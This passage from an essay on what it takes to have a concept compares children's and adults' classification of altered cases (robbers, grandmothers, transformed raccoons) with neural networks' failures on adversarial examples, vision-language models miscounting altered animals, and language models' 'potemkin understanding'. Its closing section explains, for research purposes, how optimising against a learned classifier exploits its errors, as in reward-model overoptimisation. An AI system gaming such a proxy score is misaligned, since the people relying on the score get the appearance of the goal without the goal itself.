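How much a learner must know before she can defer is unclear, and Lucy may or may not know enough. One response is that having a concept comes in degrees. On this view, the doctor has the concept of arthritis to a high degree, Burge's patient has it to a lesser degree, and Lucy has only the beginnings of "bachelor". McKinsey describes the patient as having a "less than perfect grasp" of the concept of arthritis, and the MIT study questions include whether any sense can be made of "incompletely understanding" a content.

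Some kinds of understanding come in degrees. Fillmore discusses the word "mufti", which in its military sense means ordinary clothes worn by someone who regularly wears a uniform. Someone who has met the word in a novel may think it just means a plain suit. She will correctly apply it to the officer's suit in the story, but she will also wrongly apply it to the identical suit of the civilian next to him. If she learns that the word applies only to the clothes of people who normally wear a uniform, she understands it better. She may understand it better still when she learns why anyone in the army would want a word for this.

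Nora is harder to place on such a scale. If we go by how many people each classifies correctly, Nora has "bachelor" almost completely and Lucy hardly has it at all. But Lucy is trying to use her mother's word and making mistakes, whereas Nora is correctly applying a different concept. How well a person understands a concept is a separate question from which concept she is using, and only the first is plainly a matter of degree.

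People's willingness to say that Lucy "sort of" has the concept does not settle whether having a concept is a matter of degree. In experiments by Armstrong and the Gleitmans, volunteers rated some even numbers as better examples than others, though they knew that a number is either even or not. But nobody has specified how many true beliefs about bachelors a four-year-old needs before she can think that her uncle is one. "Has the concept" may have open texture too, in which case there may not yet be a fact about whether Lucy has it for a better test to discover.

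## How children and adults classify altered cases

Lucy, the child who thinks that a bachelor is a man with an untidy flat, is invented, but real children often use words in a similar way. Psychologists study this by telling a child about someone who has the usual signs of a robber but hasn't robbed anybody, or someone who has robbed people but shows none of the signs. They have also given adults altered cases to classify. A wrong answer can have several explanations, and some experiments distinguish between them much better than others.

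### Robbers and grandfathers

In 1984 the psychologists Frank Keil and Nancy Batterman read stories to children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, and asked whether a word, such as "robber", applied to the person in each story. In one, a smelly, mean old man with a gun in his pocket takes the family's colour television, which the child's parents no longer want and have told him he can have. In another, a friendly woman hugs the child and then carries off the family's toilet without permission. The man looks the way a child might expect a robber to look, but only the woman has stolen anything.

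According to *A Rational Constructivist Account of the Characteristic-to-Defining Shift* (Mollica, Wade and Piantadosi, 2017), the younger children were more willing than the older ones to apply a word when a story had the word's typical features but not its defining ones. *Logical word learning* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2021) describes a similar pair of stories about grandfathers, one about a nice old man who isn't related to the child and one about a parent's evil father. Children averaging five years and seven months old were more likely than those averaging nine years and nine months to accept the nice old man as a grandfather, and less likely to accept the evil father. Some of the older children also made mistakes.

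Psychologists call this change the characteristic-to-defining shift. It happens at different times for different words, so a child may apply one word by its definition while still applying another by its typical features. Mollica and colleagues take this as evidence that the shift depends on what children know about a subject rather than on their general maturity. They quote an interview in which a six-year-old says that an uncle is a man who is related to you, then adds that uncles knew you when you were a baby and sometimes build houses or join the army. The child has part of the definition but doesn't say how an uncle has to be related to you.

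Suppose a six-year-old calls the man with the gun a robber. She may have a concept of frightening visitors but not of robbery. She may have the concept of robbery but have missed the parents' permission, which comes at the end of a long sentence. Or she may have understood the whole story and still answered from the man's appearance, as an adult in a hurry might. The paired stories would identify a child who says yes to everything or guesses at random, but they don't distinguish between the three explanations above, because a child who missed the permission could still base her answer on the gun.

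Mollica and Piantadosi raise a related worry about studies in which children have to produce or explain words for relatives. Young children may not understand the task, and older ones may know more than they can put into words. The pattern of mistakes can help show whether children understood the task. In a study in Zinacantán, a Maya community in Mexico, four- and five-year-olds who misused words for siblings never applied them to people with different parents, but half of their mistakes were about the person's sex. Eight- to ten-year-olds no longer made that mistake, though they still confused older and younger siblings. Children who had misunderstood the questions would be unlikely to apply the words only to people with the same parents.

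### Why children might start with the signs

One explanation of the shift is that children first store whole examples and only later become able to form abstract rules. Mollica and colleagues used a computer model to test whether the shift requires such a change. Two people drew their family trees and described each relative with ten adjectives, which gave 109 distinct features for one family and 88 for the other. From the start, the model could form rules either from these features, such as "outgoing", or from a person's sex and position in the tree. When two rules fit the evidence equally well, it favored the shorter one. The model was then given examples of people using "brother", "grandma", "mother" and "uncle", and one in ten of these examples was random.

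After three examples of "grandma" from one family, the model's most probable rules were that grandmas are outgoing, nosy, or small. After thirteen examples, the most probable rule was "parent of a parent", which includes grandfathers, followed by "outgoing" and then the correct definition. Further examples favoured the definition because they included grandfathers and outgoing relatives who weren't grandmothers, which the other two rules misclassified. The model shifted from traits to family relations for all four words, although it hadn't learned the correct rule for "uncle" after 250 examples.

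A learner like this one can therefore make the shift without a new way of thinking, but only if the signs are useful and imperfect. Mollica and colleagues point out that if the signs picked out exactly the right people, an ideal learner would never have to give them up. The newcomer in the town is in that situation, although her rule combines a definition with a sign, and the two kinds of rule were separate in the model.

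A child can also learn what matters by being told. Mollica and Piantadosi report that adopted four- and five-year-olds know more about kinship than other children their age. An adult may have explained to them what makes someone a parent, though the finding doesn't establish this.

### Grandmothers

In a study published in 1982, Barbara Landau showed children and adults pictures and asked them to pick out a grandmother and explain their choice. According to Steele and Thomas, in *Navigating Family Ties*, the younger children were more likely to pick an old woman than a woman shown with someone who could be her daughter and the daughter's baby. Five- and six-year-olds tended to cite features such as grey hair and wrinkles, while seven- to ten-year-olds and adults more often mentioned the family relationship.

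Landau concluded that people of every age she tested had both the signs and the definition, although this summary makes it sound as if the younger children had only the signs and the older people only the definition. Many who picked a woman because she looked old still gave the definition as their reason, and those who picked a woman with a grandchild also preferred her to look old. The pictures mainly tested the concept's identification procedure, and the request for reasons mainly tested its core.

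Choosing the old woman as the grandmother isn't clearly a mistake, because a picture can't show that one person is the mother of another's parent. A woman standing beside a younger woman and a baby could be an aunt or a neighbour, so a person who knows the definition might reasonably guess that the older-looking woman is the grandmother. Keil and Batterman's stories avoid this problem by stating who is whose father. Landau partly made up for the pictures' ambiguity by asking children for their reasons, but this depends on children being able to explain themselves.

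Steele and Thomas tested what 64 American children, nearly all four or five years old, knew about their families without asking them to explain anything. They asked each child to imagine that Mum was sad and needed a hug, and to say which grandmother she would want it from, using the family's names for the grandparents. Of 60 children, 42 chose Mum's mother over Dad's mother. When the question was about Dad, 48 of 60 chose his mother.

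Because children could get this right by matching people they often see together, the researchers also asked whom Mum would go to if she wanted to learn about something only Dad's mother was good at. Of 57 children, 42 chose Dad's mother, so they were not just matching Mum with the person she usually sits next to.

Partway through the study, the researchers began asking children what a grandmother is. None of the 30 children they asked gave a correct definition, and 13 said they didn't know. One child said that grandparents are old and use a stick to keep their balance. The child's parent pointed out that the child's own grandparents were nearly all healthy and had no sticks, so the child can't have learned to associate sticks with grandparents by watching them.

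The children who couldn't define "grandmother" answered the questions about hugs and skills the same way as the rest, so a failed definition is poor evidence that a child doesn't understand who is connected to whom. But as Steele and Thomas acknowledge, the children needed only one link to answer the questions about hugs, between a parent and that parent's mother, while the definition requires two links in the right order. A child might know that Oma is close to Mum without knowing that this has anything to do with why she is a grandmother.

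### The raccoon and the tyre

In later experiments, Keil told children about animals and objects that someone had altered. JoVE, which publishes filmed demonstrations of experiments, describes a story in which a raccoon is changed step by step until it looks exactly like a skunk, black with a white stripe, and smells like one because of implanted glands. Keil then asked the children whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. In JoVE's example of an altered artefact, a tyre becomes a shoe.

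In JoVE's version of the scoring, a child who says the animal is still a raccoon scores 3, one who is unsure scores 2, and one who says it has become a skunk gets the lowest score. Children are expected to agree readily that the tyre is now a shoe but to resist saying that the raccoon is now a skunk. Keil found that this resistance developed with age. Most kindergartners said the animal was a skunk, while most fourth-graders said it was still a raccoon.

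The older children apparently believed that shape and use make something a shoe, but that appearance doesn't make an animal a raccoon. They called the altered tyre a shoe, so they weren't following a general rule that things stay what they were, and they weren't just reporting how things looked, since they still called the raccoon a raccoon when it looked like a skunk.

The youngest children's answers are harder to interpret. Answering "skunk" could mean that they had no concept of a raccoon beyond its appearance. But Keil also told stories in which an animal only wore a costume, and even kindergartners said it was still the same kind of animal. They also denied that a porcupine made to look like a cactus had become a cactus. So in some cases they could distinguish an animal's kind from its appearance. They may have thought that surgery, unlike a costume, can turn one mammal into another,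 which would be a mistake about biology but not necessarily about what the words "raccoon" and "skunk" mean.

A child who considers only appearance and a child who has a theory about surgery can therefore give the same answer. Questions about the animal's parents and babies could help distinguish them. If two children say the altered animal is a skunk, but one expects it to have baby raccoons and the other expects baby skunks, they probably understand the case differently.

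Another problem is that children may remember facts about familiar animals instead of working out an answer. Asplin (1998) used Keil's method with fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults. Some stories were about familiar things, such as a raccoon that surgeons made to look like a skunk, or an umbrella that became a flag. Others were about unfamiliar natural kinds. Nobody can have learned from experience what the young of a newly discovered species are like, so anyone who expects them to belong to their parents' species must be applying a general rule.

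### The pizza and the coin

In a 1989 paper, Lance Rips asked adults about a disc whose size was between that of a coin and that of a pizza. They tended to say that it was more similar to the coin but more likely to be a pizza. This was reasonable, because a mint makes every coin of a given value the same size, while a cook can make a pizza as small as they like. Similarly, a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon is more likely to be a watermelon.

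Hardly anyone has eaten a pizza three inches across. The adults classified the disc by considering what sizes coins and pizzas could be, not only the sizes they had seen. This is a modest example of counterfactual competence, and the newcomer could imitate it. If she asked herself whether an unmarried man could put on a ring, she would have to say yes, but that wouldn't tell her whether to keep calling him a bachelor.

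Rips used results like this to argue that people don't classify things simply by how similar they are to typical members of a category. A defender of similarity can reply that people also store how much the members of a category vary. The disc is only slightly outside the usual range of sizes for pizzas but far outside the narrow range for coins, so people could classify it by comparing it with each range, without a rule about what a coin has to be.

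It is also unclear how often adults reason in this way. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found that people's similarity judgments differed from their classifications only when they had to think aloud. Talking through the problem probably prompted them to consider the official size of coins. An adult who answers "coin" without talking may know about mints but not have thought of them, so even a clearly wrong answer may not reveal a gap in knowledge.

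Rips also told adults about a bird-like creature that chemical waste changed until it looked and behaved like an insect, although its young were normal. Participants tended to rate it as more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. The case resembles the raccoon Keil described to children, and the ratings seem to show that the shift away from classifying by appearance is complete by adulthood.

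James Hampton, Zachary Estes and Sabrina Simmons studied transformed animals again in 2007 and found less agreement. Many of the adults they tested took a creature's new appearance and behaviour into account when deciding what kind of animal it was. It would be strange to conclude that these adults lacked the concept of a bird, since they could recognise birds, draw inferences about them and learn new facts about them. If an adult can answer "insect" and still have the concept, a five-year-old's answer of "skunk" is not enough by itself to show that the child lacks the concept being tested.

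The raccoon and the bird also differ from Tom because his story leaves nothing more to find out about him. Someone who hears that chemicals have transformed a bird may reasonably wonder how much of its body has changed, and whether it is still a bird after such a complete change. The experiment may have collected different opinions about an unsettled case.

### Do people believe in essences?

Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony coined the term "psychological essentialism" for the view that people treat many things as having a hidden nature that makes them what they are. The view is about what people believe, so it could be true even if species have no essences. A person may assume that something has an essence without knowing what the essence is, as Margolis's child does with bees. In *Concepts and Categories*, Medin and Rips describe a weaker assumption, shared by most researchers, that things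 belong to a category for a principled reason rather than arbitrarily.

Essentialism can explain Keil's results. On this view, older children think the raccoon is still a raccoon because its essence survives the operation, but they accept that a tyre can be made into a shoe because they don't think a shoe has an essence. Essentialism also explains why the cause of a change can matter. People who believe in magic, or who think that eating something can pass on its nature, may accept a transformation that a biologist would reject. Two people who both believe an animal has an essence can therefore classify the altered animal differently because they disagree about what could change that essence.

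The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that the experiments don't show this much. A child's belief in certain causal laws is enough to explain why the child says the altered animal is still a raccoon. For example, the child may think that raccoons normally grow masks and striped tails, and that dyeing an animal's fur doesn't stop it being a raccoon. The child doesn't also have to believe that something inside raccoons is responsible for these traits. This seems a fair criticism of the raccoon study, because the child would give the same answer with or without that belief.

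The word "water" raises a different difficulty, because people do not rely only on how much H2O they think a liquid contains when they use it. In 1994 Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much H2O various liquids contained, and they gave tea a higher estimate than some liquids they call water, such as swamp water. Where a liquid comes from and what people use it for apparently matter as well. Essentialists hold that people think being H2O is what makes something water. They could answer that "water" has a strict sense and a loose one, and that people know tea is mostly water. An experimenter would then have to find out which sense a participant had in mind before treating any answer as a mistake.

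### Reasoning about every possible instance

All these experiments used words that the participants already knew, and the experimenters could not know which examples the participants had learned them from. Kemp, Han and Jern (2011), in *Concept Learning and Modal Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching adults new concepts on a computer, which let them control every example. They distinguish between classifying instances, producing new ones, and reasoning about all possible instances. Someone who understands "taller", for example, can say which of two people is taller, and can also say that no two people could each be taller than the other.

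In their first experiment, 14 adults learned which objects each of six aliens liked. The objects varied in colour, size and the position of a ball. For each alien, participants saw three groups of three objects. The alien's preferences were marked in the first two groups, and participants predicted its preferences in the third. Some aliens liked a certain colour or position. One liked duplicates, meaning objects identical to another object in the same group. An object can be a duplicate in one group and not in the next, so remembering which objects the alien had liked before didn't help.

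Kemp and colleagues compared the answers with a formal model in which each concept is a rule that picks out its instances in every possible group. Before any examples, the probability of a rule r is proportional to

0.5^|r|

where |r| is the number of symbols needed to write it, so each extra symbol halves the probability. The model then considers how many groups of objects a rule allows. If c groups have the right number of objects and the right number of instances, each of them has probability 1/c. A rule that allows fewer groups therefore gains more when one of those groups appears. For every alien, at least ten of the 14 participants gave the answers that the model rated most probable.

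This experiment still tested only classification. In the second, 15 adults learned the preferences of five pairs of aliens. For each pair, they saw two groups of four objects marked for one alien and two groups marked for the other, but never an object marked for both. They then rated six statements on a seven-point scale. One was that there could be a group in which both aliens liked the same object. Participants who rated any of the first five statements at 4 or above had to build a group that fitted it. This is a useful check because someone who had misunderstood a statement would probably build a group that didn't fit it.

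Most ratings were close to the model's predictions. When two aliens liked different ball positions, participants said that no object could please both. When one alien liked a certain ball position and the other liked a certain colour, participants were confident that an object could please both. In another pair, the first alien liked any object with a certain ball position, and the second liked such objects only if they also had a certain colour and size. Participants inferred that the first alien would like everything the second liked, but could also like things the second would not. "Bachelor" and the ring rival are related in the same way.

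The main exception was a pair in which one alien liked duplicates and the other liked objects with no duplicate. No object can be both within the same group. Eight participants saw this and rated the statement that one object could please both aliens 2 or less, but five rated it 6 or more. Many of those five described the first alien's taste as a complicated list of alternatives, roughly "this sort of object or that sort". Kemp and colleagues suggest that they had looked one by one at the objects the alien liked, without comparing them with the others in the group.

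A list like this can fit every marked example and still be the wrong rule. If these participants had only had to sort the objects they had already seen, they might have made no mistakes. The question about possible groups revealed their errors, and their written descriptions showed that the errors came from the rule they had learned rather than from a slip. This comes closer than Keil's stories to showing that someone has learned a rival concept, though the concepts were artificial and there were few participants.

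The model also shows how a sensible learner could end up with the newcomer's rule. Suppose that a person is either a man or a woman, either married or unmarried, and either wearing a ring or not. The teacher's rule then allows two kinds of bachelor, with and without a ring, and the newcomer's allows only the kind without. The model assumes that the teacher's examples come evenly from the kinds the correct rule allows, so a bachelor without a ring is twice as probable if the newcomer's rule is correct. If the teacher points out only bachelors, ten without rings favour the newcomer's rule by 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. Even if the ring clause added five symbols to the rule, the extra length would count against it by only 32 to 1.

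A teacher who also pointed out people who aren't bachelors would give her some evidence for the teacher's simpler rule. There are six possible kinds of non-bachelor under that rule and seven under hers, so each example of a non-bachelor favours the teacher's rule by 7 to 6. But a few of these wouldn't outweigh the evidence from the ten bachelors. Her mistake would come from assuming that the people in the town are a fair sample of the people there could be. If she assumed only that her examples came from the town, they would fit both rules equally well.

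## How trained machines classify altered cases

Unlike Keil, who studied children, researchers who study artificial neural networks can choose every example the learner sees, change one detail of a picture while leaving the rest alone, and examine what happens inside the learner as it answers. A neural network is a program with very many adjustable settings, called weights, and training changes the weights until the program's answers match the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so researchers have to test the network on altered cases or look inside it to find out whether the rule contains anything like a ring clause.

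### Shortcuts, textures and invisible changes

Most photographs of cows also show grass. Networks that recognised cows in such photographs often failed when the cow stood on a beach. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shortcut learning" for this and many similar failures, in which a rule works on ordinary test pictures but relies on something that merely accompanies the target, such as grass. A wider collection of photographs would expose this particular shortcut, because some would show cows on beaches.

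Geirhos had earlier tested people and networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually classified these pictures by shape, while standard networks usually classified them by texture. Networks relied more on shape after training on pictures with misleading textures, so the standard networks' reliance on texture came at least partly from their training examples, in which cat-shaped things nearly always had fur.

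In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, yet a network that had classified the originals correctly got the altered versions wrong, labeling a school bus "ostrich", for example. They found the alterations by searching for small changes to the pixels that would greatly affect the network's answer. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. They are hypothetical cases because an ordinary camera would almost never produce one.

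### Signs that really do predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples can occur because a network has learned "non-robust features", patterns that are highly predictive in natural data but brittle and incomprehensible to people.

In their framework, a feature is a function f that turns a picture x into a number. Let the label y be +1 for cats and −1 for everything else. The feature is useful if the average of

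y · f(x)

over natural pictures is positive, so that the feature tends to be high for cats and low for other things. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each picture, within set limits, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that an attacker can defeat in this way is non-robust.

The same calculation works for the men of the town. Suppose again that 30% are unmarried without rings, 50% are married with rings and 20% are married without rings. Let y be +1 for bachelors and each feature be +1 or −1, and suppose the attacker can add or remove rings.

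| Feature | Average in the town | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| "Wears no ring" | 0.6 | −1 |
| "Unmarried male who does not wear a wedding ring" | 1 | 0.4 |
| "Unmarried" | 1 | 1 |

"Wears no ring" is a useful non-robust feature. It classifies most men in the town correctly, but an attacker who changes who wears a ring can make it misclassify all of them. The newcomer's rule combines this feature with marital status, so it still classifies the married men correctly under attack.

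To show that networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly until a trained network put them in a different class, and then labelled them with that class. A person would see a dog labelled "cat" and think the label was a mistake. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a version in which the new classes were random, so only the non-robust features predicted the labels. A new network trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the invisible alterations must have contained features that help identify real cats. Ilyas and colleagues also made a collection that kept only the robust features, and networks trained on it in the ordinary way were harder to fool.

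This case closely resembles the ring case. In natural photographs the pattern goes with cats, but an attacker can change it without changing which animal the picture shows, just as Tom can put on a ring without marrying. The network's wrong answer comes from a rule that its training examples supported. This suggests that the network learned a rival concept or a recognition method, more than that it learned the target concept and misapplied it. But the pattern predicts cats imperfectly, and the network also uses features that people can see.

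Not every adversarial example exploits predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's particular weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful the non-robust features are. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. Ilyas's group extracted the non-robust features from networks trained on labelled pictures, so the features' usefulness may partly reflect that kind of training.

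In a 2020 discussion of these findings, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that predictive patterns people can't interpret might be real properties of things, or might be artefacts of the way networks process images. He compared such artefacts to lens flare in a photograph, which is not part of the scene but can be used to work out where the sun was by someone who understands how lenses produce it. On this reading, a network that responds to a pattern people can't interpret may still be responding to something informative, and so may be useful to science.

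Buckner's point makes the network's rule harder to dismiss, but it doesn't make that rule the concept "cat". Even if the pattern is a real and informative property of cats, the altered picture still shows a dog, so a network that classifies it as a cat has at best learned a good indicator of cats.

### Looking for the parts of a concept

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) looked for concepts inside networks, using conditions that Fodor set out in 1998. According to Fodor, concepts apply to things in the world, act as causes and effects in the mind, and are parts of thoughts and of other concepts. He also held that people learn many of their concepts and can share them. Lovering and Pavlick turned most of these conditions into four tests, leaving out learning because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn.

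The study used pictures of groups of simple shapes, in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of smooth-edged ovals. The study tested five networks, three of which had already been trained on large collections of other pictures.

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
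| Grounding | Does the answer change when a relevant feature of the picture changes and everything else stays the same? | About 98% correct |
| Types | Does a detector for "vertical", trained on some classes, work on new ones? | About 75% correct in the hardest version |
| Modularity | After deleting layout from the network's representation, can detectors still find shape and edge? | Largely yes |
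| Causality | After deleting layout, does the network stop distinguishing classes that differ only in layout? | No |

Deleting the layout information that the detectors had found stopped the detectors from working, but the networks failed the causality test because they still told layouts apart far more often than chance. Their classifications apparently depended on something else. Researchers may find the wrong property inside a network, as in Freiesleben's example of the orange basketballs, or they may find the right property in a place the network doesn't use, as in Lovering and Pavlick's result.

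The method may also explain the failure. It could delete only information that a simple linear detector can read, and the main results come from deleting just the most prominent part of that information. Deleting more of it damaged all the concepts together. Alternatively, a network may represent "dax" as a whole as well as by its parts, and classify by the whole. In a further analysis, networks recognised whole classes only after recognising the parts, at about the error rates expected if they were assembling the classes from the parts. But in most of the networks, errors on classes and errors on parts fell on different pictures until the last layer. Lovering and Pavlick regard this as inconclusive, which seems right.

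In another experiment, they gave each class its own colour. When 99% of the training pictures had the matching colour, the networks with earlier training classified about 75% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing. When every training picture had the matching colour, none could show whether colour mattered, just as no one in the town could show whether rings did. Even then, these networks went by shape about half the time, apparently because of their earlier training. A newcomer who had grown up somewhere with plenty of inherited rings might likewise ignore rings in the town, on the same evidence.

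Lovering and Pavlick argue that a network that classifies by colour may still have concepts. A simple statistical program with explicit symbols for colour and shape would also rely on colour after seeing such examples. Failure on the altered pictures therefore fits both the rival-concept diagnosis and the recognition-method one. Similarly, they argue that someone who misperceives a cat as a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. In their study of 150 people, the majority answer was right only 63% of the time, partly because fuzzy edges were hard to see.

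### Models that can define what they misapply

A language model produces text, so researchers can ask it to state a rule as well as apply one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model states a rule correctly but misapplies it.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant string of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must have the interpretation f*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation is not f*. The name comes from the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

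On this account, exams work for people because people go wrong in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A learner who makes a mistake the examiner hasn't anticipated can pass with the wrong rule.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models available by early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they had to classify examples, write new ones and edit partial ones. The published failure rates are 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

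A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The post halves all the rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate, so the 40% figures should not be halved. The post argues more convincingly that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study did not give people the same tasks for comparison. The study's claim that no human would answer as the models did therefore rests on a judgment about examples of the errors.

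One of those examples is a poem whose alternate lines should rhyme. GPT-4o explained the pattern correctly, produced a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues take this as a sign that the model lacks understanding. But a person who did the same would seem to have the concept of the rhyme scheme and to have made a mistake, and noticing one's own errors is part of Allen's criterion for attributing a concept to an animal. The comparison with a person is weakened by the fact that definitions of rhyme schemes are common in the text that models learn from, so the model may have repeated one without using it to choose the word.

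The researchers also tested for inconsistency by asking a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asking it separately whether the result was an example. With the doubling removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, 1.5% of the time. Nora would do very well on this test, because every bachelor she described would have a bare finger and she would accept them all when she saw the list again. Frequent contradiction is therefore evidence against a rival concept, since a learner using one would answer consistently. It suggests that the model either applies the target concept carelessly or has no stable rule.

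In a broader version of the test, models wrote new questions related to one they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Even o3-mini graded about a third of the answers incorrectly by its own standard. But part of the test required the model to write a slightly incorrect answer on purpose, so some of the inconsistency may come from difficulty in writing subtle errors.

Studies of newer models have found related gaps using different experiments. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge whether definitions were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning switched on, did best but still failed clearly on at least a quarter of the terms. GPT-5.2 often reasoned accurately about a definition but then rejected it for lacking something that a correct definition doesn't need. This is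 a mistake about how complete a definition has to be, and may not reflect a misunderstanding of the concept being defined. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested models on newly coined Chinese expressions. Even models that were good at describing what an expression meant often failed to restore the form it came from.

### Counting the legs of a familiar animal

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five from the first half of 2025 on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed. The pictures included 91 altered animals, among them birds with three legs and mammals with five, as well as altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy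 was 17.05% on the altered pictures and 2.12% on the altered animals. About three-quarters of all their answers about the altered pictures would normally have been right.

When a model says that a five-legged puma has four legs, its error is about the number of legs, not the kind of animal. The concept being tested is the number of legs in the picture, but the model could instead be using the number that this kind of animal usually has. These numbers are the same for every ordinary photograph of a healthy puma, so a perfect score on such photographs can't show which one the model is using.

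The models did not fail simply because they couldn't see the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a simple detector on the output of the models' visual components, and it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. Lovering and Pavlick's causality test is a reason for caution, because information that a detector can read may play no part in the model's answer. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals but almost perfectly on an unbiased test of counting with animals, so they were able to count but didn't use that ability on the altered animals.

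People also made mistakes on the altered pictures in the study by Vo and colleagues, scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, criticise the test for including large counts and geometric figures, which make it hard to tell whether errors come from relying on expectations or from ordinary difficulty with counting. They made 554 pairs of pictures, mostly with small counts, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' average score fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual count. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores are based on majority answers from groups of 25, which hide individual mistakes.

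*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in older models. Its prompts stated what is normally true before asking about the picture, which makes the test harder.

| Study | Who answered | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, 2025 | Five models, average | 100% | 17.05% |
| Sun and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
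| Sun and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2026 | 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the pictures and questions differ between them. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for their main results. When they switched it on for four models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points on average.

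Some models may now do much better. In October 2026, AnotherWrapper's *Vlmsarebiased leaderboard*, on a site that compares model prices, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on the test by Vo and colleagues, and the smaller Seed 2.0 Mini at 58.4%. The site doesn't describe the method behind these scores, so they need confirmation. Even a confirmed score would be hard to interpret, because the test pictures have been public since 2025. If a developer trains a model on pictures of five-legged animals, those animals become natural cases for that model.

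*Beyond Perception Errors* shows that such training can have a narrow effect. After the two Qwen models practiced counting legs on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals, their accuracy on altered animals rose from 0% to between about 22% and 35%. They improved less, and less consistently, on other altered things. They had learned something about legs but still tended to recall a number instead of counting.

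Instruction also did little to correct the models, whereas Alice stopped relying on rings after one short explanation. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures were digitally altered and that they should count only what was visible. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues found that showing models examples of animals with extra legs didn't help, and some responses expressed doubt that the examples were genuine.

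Alzahrani and colleagues also intervened inside 14 of the models, making them give more weight to the part of the picture that mattered. This raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, even with the best of twelve settings chosen for each model. It is still better evidence than a detector can provide, because the intervention changed the answers. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. The models seem to recall the usual number partly because they recognise the animal in the picture.

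These results best support the recognition-method diagnosis, at least for the models tested. The models can count, but when a subject is familiar they often identify it and recall a number instead of counting. A simple mistake would be a better explanation if a reminder corrected the error. The models are also less likely to have a full rival concept, since a model that took "how many legs" to mean "how many legs normally" should give the normal number consistently. In the study by Alzahrani and colleagues, the models answered correctly for about half the altered pictures, and they did better when features had been added than when they had been removed.

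### Searching for a particular answer

Such errors matter little while altered cases are rare, but they matter more when someone uses a classifier to guide a search. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about systems that plan or learn by seeking a high score from a classifier trained on human judgments.

Suppose Nora's rule has never been wrong about anyone in the town. The mayor wants more people to marry, so she uses a planning program to find the cheapest way to reduce the number of bachelors, as counted by Nora's rule. Because rings cost less than weddings, the program recommends giving every unmarried man a ring. The count falls to zero, but nobody has married.

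Searching for the highest-scoring candidate changes the sample distribution, so the guarantees for learning from random examples no longer apply. The change is most harmful if cases the classifier wrongly accepts are easier to produce than genuine instances. Even errors that occur naturally become a problem. If a classifier wrongly accepts one candidate in a million, a search through a billion candidates will find about a thousand of these errors. If they score higher than the genuine instances, the search will choose one every time.

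Adversarial examples come from this kind of search. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied a less hostile version in 2022. They trained one model to imitate the judgments of another, which stood in for human judges, and then optimised a language model's answers to score highly with the imitation. At first, both models gave the answers rising scores. With further optimisation, the imitation's scores kept rising while the original's fell.

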